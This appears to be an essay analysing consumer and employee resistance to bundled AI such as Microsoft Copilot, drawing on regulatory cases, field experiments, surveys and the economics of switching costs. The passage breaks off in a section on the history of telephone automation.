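Australia was one of the six countries where Microsoft first tried adding Copilot to its home subscriptions at a higher price. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft announced in a blog post that the Personal plan would rise from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. At least 30 days before renewal, it emailed about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically, and it wrote to subscribers again seven days before. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national consumer regulator, these messages gave people two options, paying the new price or cancelling.

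Subscribers had a third option, the Classic plans, which kept the old features at the old price, without Copilot. The regulator, the ACCC, found that subscribers could reach these plans only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. Microsoft's online store did not mention them. The ACCC learned of the plans from customers who had started to cancel, and it also followed the discussion on Reddit, so the complaints had an effect in this case.

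On 27 October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court. In its *Concise Statement* (2025), the ACCC alleges that Microsoft gave subscribers the false impressions that they had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription, that they had to pay more, and that their only alternative was to cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft knew many consumers were sceptical of Copilot and deliberately hid the Classic plans to reduce the number of people who opted out. The court has not ruled on these allegations, though the alleged motive is consistent with the arithmetic of users A and B.

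Microsoft apologised within two weeks. "In hindsight, we could have been clearer," it told iTnews (*Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). It offered a refund to eligible subscribers who moved to a Classic plan by 31 December 2025. The refund was not part of a settlement, according to *Hidden Choices* (2025), a note by the Australian law firm Maddocks, and the regulator continued its case.

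Subscribers had to opt in to the refund. The apology, which Bruce D (2025) posted on a Microsoft forum, listed staying on the current plan as the first option, and anyone who did nothing kept Copilot and paid the higher price. Microsoft confirmed to Office Watch that some links in the emails did not work. The offer covered only Australian subscribers, although those in the other five pilot countries had received similar messages.

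iTnews passed on an estimate that refunds could cost up to A$175 million. That looks like an outer limit. Even if all 2.7 million people had been on the Personal plan and paying monthly, at A$5 a month extra, one year's increase would come to A$162 million. The number of people who took the refund would be the best single measure of consumer refusal anywhere, because Microsoft had told them plainly about the alternative and offered them money back. The trial may yet bring that number out.

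Microsoft is defending the claim. In February 2026, Maddocks' *Customer Data and Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2026) forecast a trial by 2027, and the court had not ruled by early December 2026. The regulator wants penalties, an injunction and compensation for subscribers. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained or, if the court can't determine the benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover during the breach. If a million people had each paid A$50 that they would otherwise have kept, three times the benefit would be A$150 million.

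### The law as a brake on bundling

European regulators are investigating the same complaint. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June into whether Microsoft made it clear enough that the more expensive plan included AI. It is also concerned that Microsoft moved customers to that plan unless they withdrew. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation on 27 July. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the British price of the Personal plan as £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without. The British authority has made no finding and expects to gather evidence until December, according to its case page.

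These cases are about what Microsoft told people before charging them, so a regulator that wins will get clearer emails, refunds and perhaps a fine, but the AI will stay in the product. As Maddocks points out, Australian law does not yet ban manipulative design as such, so the regulator has to show that Microsoft misled people, not just that it made the cheaper plan hard to find.

The law is also slow. Annual subscribers who stayed with Microsoft have renewed twice since October 2024, and the Australian trial has not begun. A judgment in 2027 will do little to slow the spread of Copilot in home subscriptions, though it could make other vendors more wary of hiding their AI-free plans. Britain's new rules on subscription contracts should take effect in spring 2027, according to the law firm TLT.

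Competition law could go further because it can deal with the bundle itself. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, is also investigating Microsoft's business software and must decide by February 2027 whether to give the company a special status that would allow the CMA to impose rules on it. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the investigation covers Copilot features in the Office apps when Microsoft supplies them to businesses and public bodies, but not when it supplies them to private individuals. The consumers who complained most strongly about the bundle therefore have to rely on weaker legal protection.

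### How often protest has changed a product for good

Companies' concessions on bundled AI are not always permanent, as Microsoft's changes to Windows in 2026 show. In March, Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, promised to cut unnecessary Copilot buttons, beginning with those in the Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. That spring Microsoft also stopped automatically installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on PCs that had its Office apps, but later in the year it resumed doing so outside Europe. The exception for Europe probably owes more to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own products, than to Europeans thinking differently about Copilot. Neither the pause nor the return can have changed deployment much, because people still have to open the app once it is installed.

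Other protests had mixed results. Google let website owners opt out of its AI summaries in June 2026 but denied American schools the same choice in November. Microsoft apologized to its Australian subscribers and offered them a refund, but kept Copilot in the standard plan. Firefox users got their off switch, which has lasted ten months. All of these companies kept the AI in their products. The lasting gains were controls for people who already objected, which leave everyone else on the default. These are prominent cases and not a random sample, so we can't estimate a success rate from them, but they suggest that a forecast should treat delays and extra off switches as more likely than the withdrawal of a bundle.

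### From opt-outs to a refusal rate

A company that knows how many people opted out can make a first estimate of refusal by correcting for those who never knew they could:

refusal rate ≈ share who opted out ÷ share who knew they could

Suppose a vendor moves all 1,000 subscribers of a product to a plan with AI. Thirty of them downgrade to a plan without it, and a survey finds that 150 knew that plan existed. The opt-out rate is 3% overall, but 20% among those who knew about the plan. Applying the 20% to all subscribers gives an estimate of 200 refusers.

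The 3% is too low, because most subscribers never had a real choice. The 20% is probably too high. If the plan appears only during cancellation, as in Australia, most people who know about it were already trying to leave. Some of the thirty may also have liked the AI and wanted the lower price. The Australian regulator allows for both motives in its claim. One way to separate avoiding the AI from saving money is to count the people who turn the assistant off in the app's settings and stay on the same plan, since they save nothing.

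Surveys, by contrast, overcount refusers. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 say in a survey that they do not want AI in the product, but the logs show that 100 of them used the assistant last month. A few may have clicked by mistake, and others may use it because their children or their employer expect it, but they all count as users in a forecast of deployment. That leaves at most 250 refusers. Some of the 250 would have had no use for the assistant even if they had liked it, so the number of refusers is lower still.

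Usage data limit how high the refusal rate can be. If 400 of 1,000 subscribers used the assistant last month, at most 600 can be refusing it. In this example the refusal rate is between 3% and 25%, and narrowing that range requires an experiment. A vendor such as Microsoft could quickly run one by showing a random group of subscribers a plain choice between the two plans and counting the answers.

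The Italian survey allows a rough estimate for consumer AI as a whole. In its sample, 20% of people were non-users, but only 31% lacked a degree, compared with 85% of Italians. The researchers weighted their results by gender, age and region, which made almost no difference, but not by education. Non-use was 29% among people without a degree and 15% among graduates. Weighting those rates by each group's share of the population raises the estimate of non-use to 27%.

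| Share of adults | In the sample | Weighted by education |
|---|---|---|
| Had not used a chatbot in the past year | 20% | 27% |
| Stayed away deliberately | 12% | 16% |
| Stayed away deliberately and had no interest in ever using one | 4% | 5% |

The second and third rows assume that deliberate non-users make up the same share of non-users at every level of education. That may be wrong, since non-users without degrees could be more likely to lack the skills than the desire. People who volunteer for an online survey about AI are probably more interested in it than others, which would make all three figures too low. The survey is also more than a year old, and some people who were avoiding chatbots then have surely tried one since.

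With those reservations, 5% to 16% is a reasonable starting range for the share of consumers who refuse AI of any kind. Refusal of one particular bundle must be at least as common, because it also includes people who prefer a rival's assistant. In a forecast, the 5% who rule out ever using a chatbot lower the adoption ceiling, while the other 11% mainly slow adoption, because better privacy, more reliable answers or a relative who shows them something useful might still persuade them.

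## Estimating resistance inside firms

An employee who dislikes Copilot usually can't downgrade or cancel it as a home subscriber can, because the employer chooses the software and pays for it. Employees can still ignore the assistant, use it just enough to satisfy a manager, or do the same work in ChatGPT. Researchers studied resistance to workplace software long before AI assistants existed, and their findings help distinguish these responses.

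### Why staff resist new software

Employees often resist software that takes control away from them. *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980) uses interviews and company documents to reconstruct how a chemical and energy manufacturer introduced a new financial system in 1975. Until then, accountants in each division had kept their own records and sent summaries to head office, so they could explain odd results before anyone else saw them. The new system put every transaction into a database that head office controlled. Head office was delighted, but the divisional accountants complained until the company set up two task forces. One division doubled its work by keeping its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, until someone took the ledgers away.

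Markus predicted that people resist more when they lose more power, and that they mind losing it to peers more than to superiors. An AI assistant could cause the same conflict if it let head office search a department's files directly, instead of relying on the department's own summaries.

A later version, *Power, politics, and MIS implementation* (1983), compares three explanations of resistance: the people, the design of the system, and the way the design interacts with the organisation. A forecast depends on which explanation is right. If resistance comes from the design, a better product will fix the problem everywhere, but if it comes from the interaction, the same product can succeed in one firm and fail in the next.

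Doctors at two hospitals resisted new modules of the same clinical software. At a community hospital, entering orders for tests took doctors up to two hours a day. Eighteen months later, a second module required them to type in their treatment instructions too, and nurses began to refuse spoken instructions. Doctors who had complained individually began to protest as a group. The hospital's board barred six of them from admitting patients, others resigned, and the emergency department could no longer function. The provincial health ministry dismissed the chief executive, and only a quarter of the software's functions stayed in use. At a university hospital, junior doctors threatened to go back to paper when the hospital introduced the pharmacy module. Managers withdrew the module to improve it and relaxed the schedule, and four years after the project began everyone was using the system.

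Few office workers have as much bargaining power as doctors, so a firm that introduces Copilot is unlikely to face a revolt. But resistance can still grow after a calm launch, and a survey in the first month can miss it.

People sometimes resist a new system that threatens nobody because they prefer what they have. Polites and Karahanna (2012) observe that earlier research dealt mainly with conscious resistance, such as reluctance to take on switching costs, and they add habit to the explanation. In their model, habitual use of the old system, the effort people have already put into it and the expected trouble of moving all create inertia. Inertia makes the new system look worse and lowers people's intention to use it, though intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

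How an employer presents the change can also matter. In the experiment in *Trapped in the Status Quo*, framing the choice in terms of gains made people less likely to switch systems, and framing it in terms of losses made them more likely. Vendors usually advertise the hours an AI assistant will save, which frames the choice as a gain. But *Examining the use of status quo bias perspective in IS research* argues that most studies of status quo bias in information systems have measured ordinary costs and benefits, not bias. If so, much of the resistance they recorded was a reasonable response to real costs, and better training and support would reduce it.

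Most of this research concerns systems that replace older ones. With bundled AI, people can keep working the old way, for example by using Word without Copilot, so their habits can last much longer.

### The soccer-ball experiment

Some of the best experimental evidence on resistance inside firms comes from Sialkot, Pakistan, where firms make about 30 million soccer balls a year. Workers cut the panels from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe a die they invented that packs the pentagons more tightly, so that a cutter gets about 272 from a sheet instead of 250. For the median firm, the new die would lower costs by 0.8%, even after paying cutters for the extra time it takes to use. That is worth about a tenth of profits, because margins are around 8%.

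In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed the cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked 18 of the firms why they were not using it, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

The cutters had good reason to be unwilling, because most firms paid them a fixed rate per ball and, in later tests, the new die took 27% longer per sheet. Pentagons account for roughly a third of cutting time, so at an unchanged rate a cutter's hourly earnings would fall by about 8%, while the owner kept the savings on material. Cutters also could not have known that the loss would be so small. Some misled their employers. One privately told the researchers that he got 10 to 12 extra pieces per sheet, then told the owner that he got "only 2 to 4".

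In September 2013, the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. In one group, they offered a cutter and a printer at each firm a bonus of about a month's pay if the workers showed the owner that they could use the die well. The other group got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those 13 firms had adopted it in the bonus group, and none had in the other group.

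The two payments totaled $270 per firm, less than the $413 a month the median firm stood to save, so owners could easily have paid this themselves. Their most common reason for not doing so was that workers would then expect extra money for every future change.

The sample is small, and the researchers also explained the conflict of interest to owners in the bonus group, which may have raised adoption by itself. Eight of the 13 firms still did not adopt within six months, so pay was not the only obstacle. But the same conflict can arise with AI wherever staff can judge a tool better than their managers can and would lose by reporting honestly. A translator who charges by the word and finds that AI doubles her speed may well keep quiet because she expects the client to cut her rate. Khandelwal, one of the researchers, similarly concludes in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that employers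 who want the truth about a new technology may have to share its benefits with workers.

The design also suggests a way to measure resistance. A firm can remove one thing staff object to from a random half of its teams, then compare use between the two halves. The difference shows how much resistance that objection was causing.

### What staff did when they got Copilot

Microsoft ran a field experiment with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 7,137 workers. Three of the researchers worked at Microsoft. A random half of the workers received Copilot in the Office programs they already used, and the researchers tracked everyone's behaviour through software logs for about six months. Firms did not require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks. *Early Impacts of M365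 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms in the same trial, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

About nine in ten of the workers who got Copilot tried it at least once. In the first weeks, 55% used it in a given week, partly because of curiosity and some firms' training sessions. The share then fell gradually and stayed around 37% in the last two months. Over the whole period, the average worker used it in 41% of weeks, and only 1.6% used it every week.

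Outright refusal can explain only a small part of this. Some of the tenth of workers who never tried Copilot forgot about it or had no use for it, so fewer than 10% refused to try it. Others may have tried it, disliked it and stopped, but the logs don't show which workers did so or whether they had gone back to ChatGPT.

Copilot use varied widely between firms. Workers used it in 6% of weeks on average at the lowest-use firm and in 75% at the highest. The firm people worked for explained 26% of the variation in their use, and their use of email, meetings and documents before the trial explained 12%. Industry explained much less than firm. Dillon and colleagues could not observe what the high-use firms did differently, though they suggest training and management as possible reasons. Markus's interaction theory would predict these differences between firms, and they are hard to reconcile with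 the idea that resistance comes mainly from workers' personalities.

If every firm had matched the best one, average use would have been 75% of weeks instead of 41%, which gives a rough limit on how much better management could raise use. That is too optimistic, because the best of 66 firms probably had some luck and staff whose work suited Copilot. Still, obstacles that vary so much between employers look removable, so they should be treated mainly as slowing adoption and only slightly as lowering its ceiling.

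Workers who got Copilot spent 1.3 hours a week less on email than the others, out of an average of 11.7. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. The researchers obtained that larger figure by dividing the 1.3 hours by the increase in the share of regular users, which must have been about 36 percentage points:

1.3 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

The calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. A forecast for a whole workforce should use the 1.3 hours, because that average includes the people who ignored the tool.

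Workers used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, but their time in meetings did not change. Dillon and colleagues found that people changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled their inbox, but not what they had to agree with colleagues. Most of the participants' close colleagues had no licence, so the trial is weak evidence of what a whole team might do. Today's assistants are far better than those of 2024, which should raise use, but firms that volunteer for a trial are probably keener on AI than most.

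### Why some people use no AI at work

Researchers can survey non-users about their reasons. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries, 20% of whom did not use generative AI. The main reasons were a lack of skill or time, no perceived need, and tools that were not good enough. Only the last reason comes close to refusal, and it weakens as the tools improve. Respondents also reported that many employers provided access to AI but fewer provided training or clear policies.

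*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 868 scientists who write programs for their research. At least 24% were not regular users of AI for programming, since 210 explained in writing why they had never tried it or did not use it regularly. Students and less experienced programmers used it most, so holdouts were more likely to be experienced people, whom a manager might expect to set an example.

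Some of them may have been right. Giray and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI slowed experienced developers down, because writing prompts and checking the results took more time than they saved on coding. Coding tools have improved greatly since both surveys, so the shares of non-users are probably lower now. Neither survey used a random sample.

Willing users run into obstacles too. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals, including a radiologist, an accountant and an animator, chosen partly because they used AI often. They had trouble getting answers that fitted their own clients and projects, and had to do extra work to make the output usable. The interviews can't be used to estimate how many people give up for this reason, but they show how someone with no objection to AI could use less of it.

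Workers can also refuse AI for some tasks and not others. Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Relief or displacement*, interviewed 22 teachers in an American school district that had adopted MagicSchool AI, an AI platform for teachers. The teachers welcomed help with routine work but worried about handing over the intellectual and personal parts of teaching. A teacher who plans lessons with AI but refuses to mark essays with it counts as a user in any weekly survey, so the usual measure misses this kind of resistance.

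### Mandates and claims of sabotage

An employer that has paid for AI has an interest in staff using it. The City of Raleigh in North Carolina bought about 200 Copilot seats, and its chief information officer told The Information that the city wanted to be sure people used what it was paying for. Microsoft helped pay for training. Other employers set targets or ask for reports. Landymore, in *Microsoft’s AI Efforts Are Faceplanting*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that adoption in Microsoft's own sales organisation rose from 20% to over 70% in a year. An executive attributed the rise to employees' growing comfort with AI, but the company had also asked employees to quantify how they used it.

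A firm can estimate how much of the rise in use under a mandate is compliance by measuring use again after the mandate ends. Suppose 80 of 200 employees use Copilot each week, a manager sets a target, and the number rises to 160. If it falls to 110 after the target ends, 30 of the 80 new users found the tool worth keeping, and the other 50 were only complying. The paid switch to Bing was a similar test, and about a third of the people who switched stayed.

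Employees who comply only on the surface are hard to identify from logs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that Harvard Business School researchers call this "symbolic adoption", in which staff appear to use the tools but quietly undermine them. Markus listed similar tactics in 1980, including entering false data, keeping duplicate records and following a system's rules while defeating its purpose.

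Claims of outright sabotage need more caution. Lichtenberg reports an April 2026 survey of 2,400 knowledge workers in which 29% admitted to actively sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44% of Gen Z respondents. The survey came from Writer, an AI company, and Workplace Intelligence, and Lichtenberg warns that both have a commercial stake in AI adoption. Respondents may also have interpreted "sabotage" differently. Somebody who ignores a chatbot and somebody who deliberately feeds it bad data may both say yes, though most managers would call only the second sabotage. Of those who admitted to sabotage, 30% said they did not want AI to take their job, which is about 9% of everyone surveyed.

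A survey by WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software, found that more than 54% of workers had bypassed their employer's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. A worker could do this once in a month and still use AI every day, so a forecast should not treat the figure as a refusal rate.

### The chatbot people chose for themselves

Some employees who ignore Copilot are using other AI, including tools their employers haven't approved. Landymore cites a survey of more than 150,000 US customers by the market research firm Recon Analytics, in which the share of paid Copilot subscribers who preferred it as their main chatbot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Citi Research found that some companies were using only about 10% of their Copilot seats. Customers complained about the confusing range of Copilot versions and about having Copilot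 forced on them. Microsoft disputed the Journal's reporting without giving specifics.

The 11.5% measures preference, so it doesn't mean that the other 88.5% had stopped using Copilot. A person can prefer ChatGPT and still ask Copilot to summarise meetings. The drop also happened while Microsoft was selling more seats, so some of it may come from new subscribers who already preferred another assistant.

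Habit may now make some employees resist the bundled tool. ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year when the Copilot trial began, and Copilot is unfamiliar to employees who learned to use AI with ChatGPT. Quality also matters, and The Information reported that Nadella privately worried that Copilot was worse than Google's Gemini at connecting to other applications.

People in other professions also use a mix of AI tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that scientists overwhelmingly preferred general chatbots such as ChatGPT to tools made for programmers. The 15 professionals in Moss and colleagues' study used two dozen AI tools between them, only one of which was Copilot. The teachers Dangol and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT and Gemini as well as the platform their district had adopted. These groups were small or self-selected, but people who use AI at work evidently don't wait for their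 employer to choose their tools.

### Telling refusal of Copilot from refusal of AI

A firm can separate the two with its own logs and one good survey. In an invented firm, all 1,000 employees have a Copilot licence, and the logs show that 370 of them used it last week, the same share as at the end of Microsoft's trial.

The firm then asks everyone which AI tools they used for work that week, on any device. The survey has to be anonymous, because people will not admit to using shadow AI if they expect trouble, and it should list the tools by name. If 450 people report using Copilot but the logs show only 370, staff are exaggerating, and the firm should doubt their other answers too.

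Suppose the answers match the logs, and 250 of the 630 people who did not use Copilot used another AI tool. The firm asks those 250 whether they have tried Copilot, and asks the other 380 why they used no AI.

| Group | Employees | Refuses Copilot | Refuses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Copilot | 370 | No | No |
| Uses another AI tool after trying and rejecting Copilot | 150 | Yes | No |
| Uses another AI tool and has never tried Copilot | 100 | Unclear | No |
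| Uses no AI, for lack of skill, time, permission or need | 280 | No | No |
| Uses no AI, by choice | 100 | Yes | Yes |

Copilot's logs show that 37% of the staff use it weekly, but 62% use AI of some kind. At least 25% refuse Copilot, and 10% refuse all AI. A forecast of Microsoft's revenue should take account of the 25%, and a forecast of the firm's total AI use should take account of the 10%. The other 280 people who don't use AI, 28% of the staff, need training, time, approval or a better reason to use it. Counting them as refusers would raise the refusal rate from 10% to 38%.

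People's stated reasons are not always their real ones, so the firm should check with an experiment. It could let a random half of the staff choose between Copilot and several other approved assistants, and give the other half only Copilot. If 70% of the first half and 62% of the second use any AI weekly, the lack of choice was keeping eight in every hundred people from using AI each week. If the figure is 62% in both halves and some people in the first have moved from Copilot to Claude, Microsoft lost users because they disliked Copilot, but that dislike did not slow the spread of AI.

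## Costing the switch to AI in an organisation

An organisation has to pay for more than the licences, even if nobody there objects to AI. Staff have to learn the tool, the IT department has to connect it to the firm's files and decide who may see what, and lawyers have to read the contract. These expenses can hold a firm back for years. A forecaster who leaves them out will wrongly blame the delay on staff who dislike AI.

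### What counts as a switching cost

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, say that a buyer faces a switching cost when changing sellers means repeating an investment specific to the current seller. The investment might be equipment, the effort of setting up a relationship, or time spent learning a product. Learning costs arise when a buyer first adopts a product, while other switching costs recur with every move. Somebody who switches from Word to Google Docs and back doesn't need to relearn Word, but a firm that returns to an old supplier may have to negotiate a new contract.

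For an organisation taking up AI, four kinds of cost matter most.

| Kind | What the organisation pays for | If it later changes to another AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Training, and slower work while staff get used to the tool | Pays again in part, since some skills carry over |
| Data | Connecting files and records, and correcting who may open them | Rebuilds the connections but keeps the corrected permissions |
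| Contracts | Legal review, and any fee for leaving an existing supplier early | Pays for a new review, but avoids the fee by waiting for renewal |
| Risk | Security tests, checks on the output, and the occasional costly mistake | Repeats most of the tests |

Farrell and Klemperer list learning and contractual costs directly. Data costs combine what they call equipment and set-up costs. They discuss risk under "experience goods", products whose quality buyers discover only by using them, and note that people tend to stay with a brand they have tried and liked. They also separate real costs, such as the hours staff need for training, from artificial ones, such as loyalty discounts, which a vendor can cancel overnight.

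Switching costs can be large even for trivial purchases. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that American households behave as if changing breakfast cereal costs them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. In another study they cite, US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to stay with their existing supplier, even after the researcher controlled for other reasons to prefer it. Both estimates are rough, because the researchers assumed that buyers ignore how today's choice affects later ones.

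Switching costs help a vendor that already has the customer. Suppose two vendors each spend $20 a year to supply one user, and changing vendor costs the user $8. In the second year, the current vendor can charge almost $28, because its rival would lose money below $20 and the user would also pay $8 to switch. Both vendors expect this, so they cut the first-year price to $12 to win the user. The user pays $40 over the two years, the same as without switching costs. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and warns that buyers usually do worse than in this example.

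Most firms were already on an office suite when AI arrived, so they are like the second-year user. A firm with 1,000 staff on Microsoft's E3 plan has paid $36,000 a year more since July 2026. If moving everyone to another suite would cost $600,000, the savings from avoiding the price rise would take almost 17 years to cover the move. So the firm stays, and its staff count as people supplied with AI.

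The same kinds of cost also hold back AI tools that need new ways of working. Farrell and Klemperer mention in a footnote that a first-time buyer usually faces a start-up cost at least as large as the cost of changing brands. This start-up cost hardly matters in many of their models because it doesn't affect which seller a buyer picks, but it is important in a forecast of deployment because it affects whether the buyer starts at all. Switching costs can therefore increase the number of people who have bundled AI while reducing the number who rely on it.

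### A firm of 1,000 people

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people at an average salary of $80,000. It buys everyone a Copilot licence at $30 a month, which comes to $360,000 a year. Switching also has a one-off cost of $600,000: $160,000 for four hours of training per employee, $240,000 of staff time to sort out data and permissions, $80,000 for contracts and $120,000 for security tests. These figures are invented, and the contract and security costs could easily be several times larger in a bank.

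Each person who uses the assistant saves 2% of their working time, about 48 minutes a week, worth $1,600 a year. The firm's annual gain is this amount multiplied by the number of users, minus the licences. The payback time is the one-off cost divided by the annual gain. At 40% use, the calculation is:

400 × $1,600 − $360,000 = $280,000 a year

$600,000 ÷ $280,000 ≈ 2.1 years

| Staff who use it | Value of time saved per year | Gain after licences | Payback | Result after five years |
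|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $400,000 | $40,000 | 15 years | −$400,000 |
| 37% | $592,000 | $232,000 | 2.6 years | +$560,000 |
| 40% | $640,000 | $280,000 | 2.1 years | +$800,000 |
| 60% | $960,000 | $600,000 | 1 year | +$2,400,000 |

Below 22.5% use, the firm never recovers its money, because the time saved is worth less than the licences cost. Increasing use from 25% to 40% raises the value of the time saved by 60%, but the gain after licence costs grows sevenfold. The 37% row matches weekly use at the end of Microsoft's trial, so for a typical firm in that trial, staff reluctance would determine whether the purchase makes sense.

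The table rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that time saved is worth its full salary value, which is true only if people use it for something useful or the firm hires fewer staff. The second is that savings start on the first day. If nobody saves any time in the first year while the firm pays for licences, payback at 40% use takes 4.4 years instead of 2.1.

Unused licences cause most of the problem at 25% use. A firm that knew in advance who would use the assistant could buy just 250 licences for $90,000 and recover its money in under two years, even with the full $600,000 of one-off costs. When the AI comes with a suite that the firm will keep anyway, the price is the same whether or not anyone uses the AI, so it doesn't affect the decision. The firm then compares $600,000 of one-off costs with benefits of $400,000 a year and gets its money back in 18 months, even at 25% use,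 so a bundle that annoys staff can still give their employer a good reason to organise the training.

### When a firm is right to wait

Waiting a year costs the firm in the example one year's gain, or $280,000 at 40% use. But waiting can save money if the firm expects to prefer a rival's assistant next year, because adopting Copilot now would mean spending part of the $600,000 again when it moves. Waiting is cheaper if that part exceeds $280,000, or 47% of the total. At 25% use, a year's gain is only $40,000, so waiting is cheaper even if the firm would have to spend as little as 7% again.

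The argument for waiting for a better product is much weaker when that product is a new version of the one the firm already has. Improvements to a bundled assistant arrive as updates, and most of the training and data work stays useful. A firm that already pays for Copilot is usually making a mistake if it puts off using it because a better version is coming.

A firm may also gain by waiting when it doesn't know how many of its staff will use the tool. Suppose 40% and 25% are equally likely. If the firm adopts at once, it gains $800,000 over five years at 40% use and loses $400,000 at 25%, an average gain of $200,000. If it first watches similar firms for a year, it adopts only if it expects 40% use, gaining $520,000 over the remaining four years, and otherwise gains and loses nothing. Its average gain is then $260,000, so waiting is better even though adopting at once is also profitable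 on average.

If every firm waits to watch the others, nobody learns anything. A firm can avoid this by running a pilot with 100 staff. If costs scale with the number of people, a pilot followed by a full launch in the good case gives an average gain of $246,000, almost as much as waiting for free information. A careful firm therefore has a good reason to run a pilot, and doing so isn't necessarily a polite way of refusing.

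The possibility of serious harm strengthens the case for going slowly. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption is best for a technology that might cause a disaster, because each year without one makes adopters more confident. Adoption in that model starts slowly and then speeds up, so a forecaster who saw only the early years could easily mistake the slow start for stubbornness.

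A firm that delays buying AI because waiting makes more financial sense would have waited even if every employee had wanted AI, so forecasters shouldn't count its delay as resistance. This kind of delay is hard to distinguish from resistance from the outside, but a firm with good reasons to wait can usually say what price, product or evidence would make it buy.

### Why organisations change slowly

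Economists who have studied in detail why institutions were slow to adopt earlier technologies mostly found sensible people doing expensive work that outsiders couldn't see, though the delay can look irrational when the new technology is obviously better.

In the early 1990s, many large organisations began moving from mainframes, the big central computers that ran their payrolls and bookings, to networks of smaller machines. Bresnahan and Greenstein's *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996) followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989. By the end of 1994, 7,515 of them (60%) had installed at least some of the new hardware, but only 1,857 (15%) had retired their last mainframe. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because about a fifth of the sites closed, moved or stopped answering the survey before it ended.

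Bresnahan and Greenstein tested several explanations for slow switching, including that computing departments were protecting their jobs. If so, sites with a lot of software written in-house should have been slow both to begin and to finish. Among sites with complex systems, those with more in-house software waited 10 to 15% longer before the first step, but did not take longer to remove their last mainframe. Dependence on a single vendor did not predict slow finishes either. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded that the main obstacle was "co-invention", the work users have to do to make a general technology fit their own business. Nobody could buy this work ready-made, because every site's programs and procedures were different.

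They also describe how many sites ran the old and new systems side by side as insurance until they trusted the new one. This could mean duplicating equipment and software worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for many months. A firm that has people redo an AI agent's work to check it is paying for the same kind of insurance, and for a while the AI makes the job more expensive.

The best-known example of a slow start is factory electrification, which the economist Paul David studied in 1990. According to a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he traced the delay largely to factories built for steam and water power, which still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Owners at first swapped the steam engine for an electric motor and kept the central system that carried power to every machine. They didn't start giving each machine its own motor until the 1920s.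 In Stanford News, Bresnahan explains that placing small motors around the building let factories rearrange the work into a logical flow. He expected offices to take even longer to learn to use computers, because "making airplanes and making bicycles is more alike" than running Wal-Mart and running Stanford.

Adding a chat pane to Word is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the old layout, since it moves the same documents through the same approvals faster. However, a firm can reorganise its approvals without demolishing a building, so established procedures should cause a shorter delay than established factories did.

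The slowest case is the American telephone company AT&T. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to replace telephone operators. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, had converted 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and finished in 1978, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). The company had money and engineers, made its own equipment, and badly needed the machines because operators made up more than half of its workforce.

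Operators not only connected calls but also timed them for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers in trouble, so AT&T had to reorganise all of that work when it automated its exchanges. It also had to replace handsets and directories, re-wire exchanges, teach millions of people to dial, and ask regulators to approve new prices. It put letters on the dial because callers were used to asking for an exchange by name. Even after these changes, the machines were profitable only in large places. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, and a city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion. Small towns didn't have this problem, so they could wait.

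Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how one awkward task can block automation. A firm performs several activities, and each combines a task of its own with one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating either task cuts the cost of an activity by α/2. When both tasks use the same method, manual or automatic, the cost is lower by a further β. Leaving out the effect of the number of activities, the cost of each is:

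- with no automation, 1 − β
- with only the shared task automated, 1 − α/2
- with everything automated, 1 − α − β

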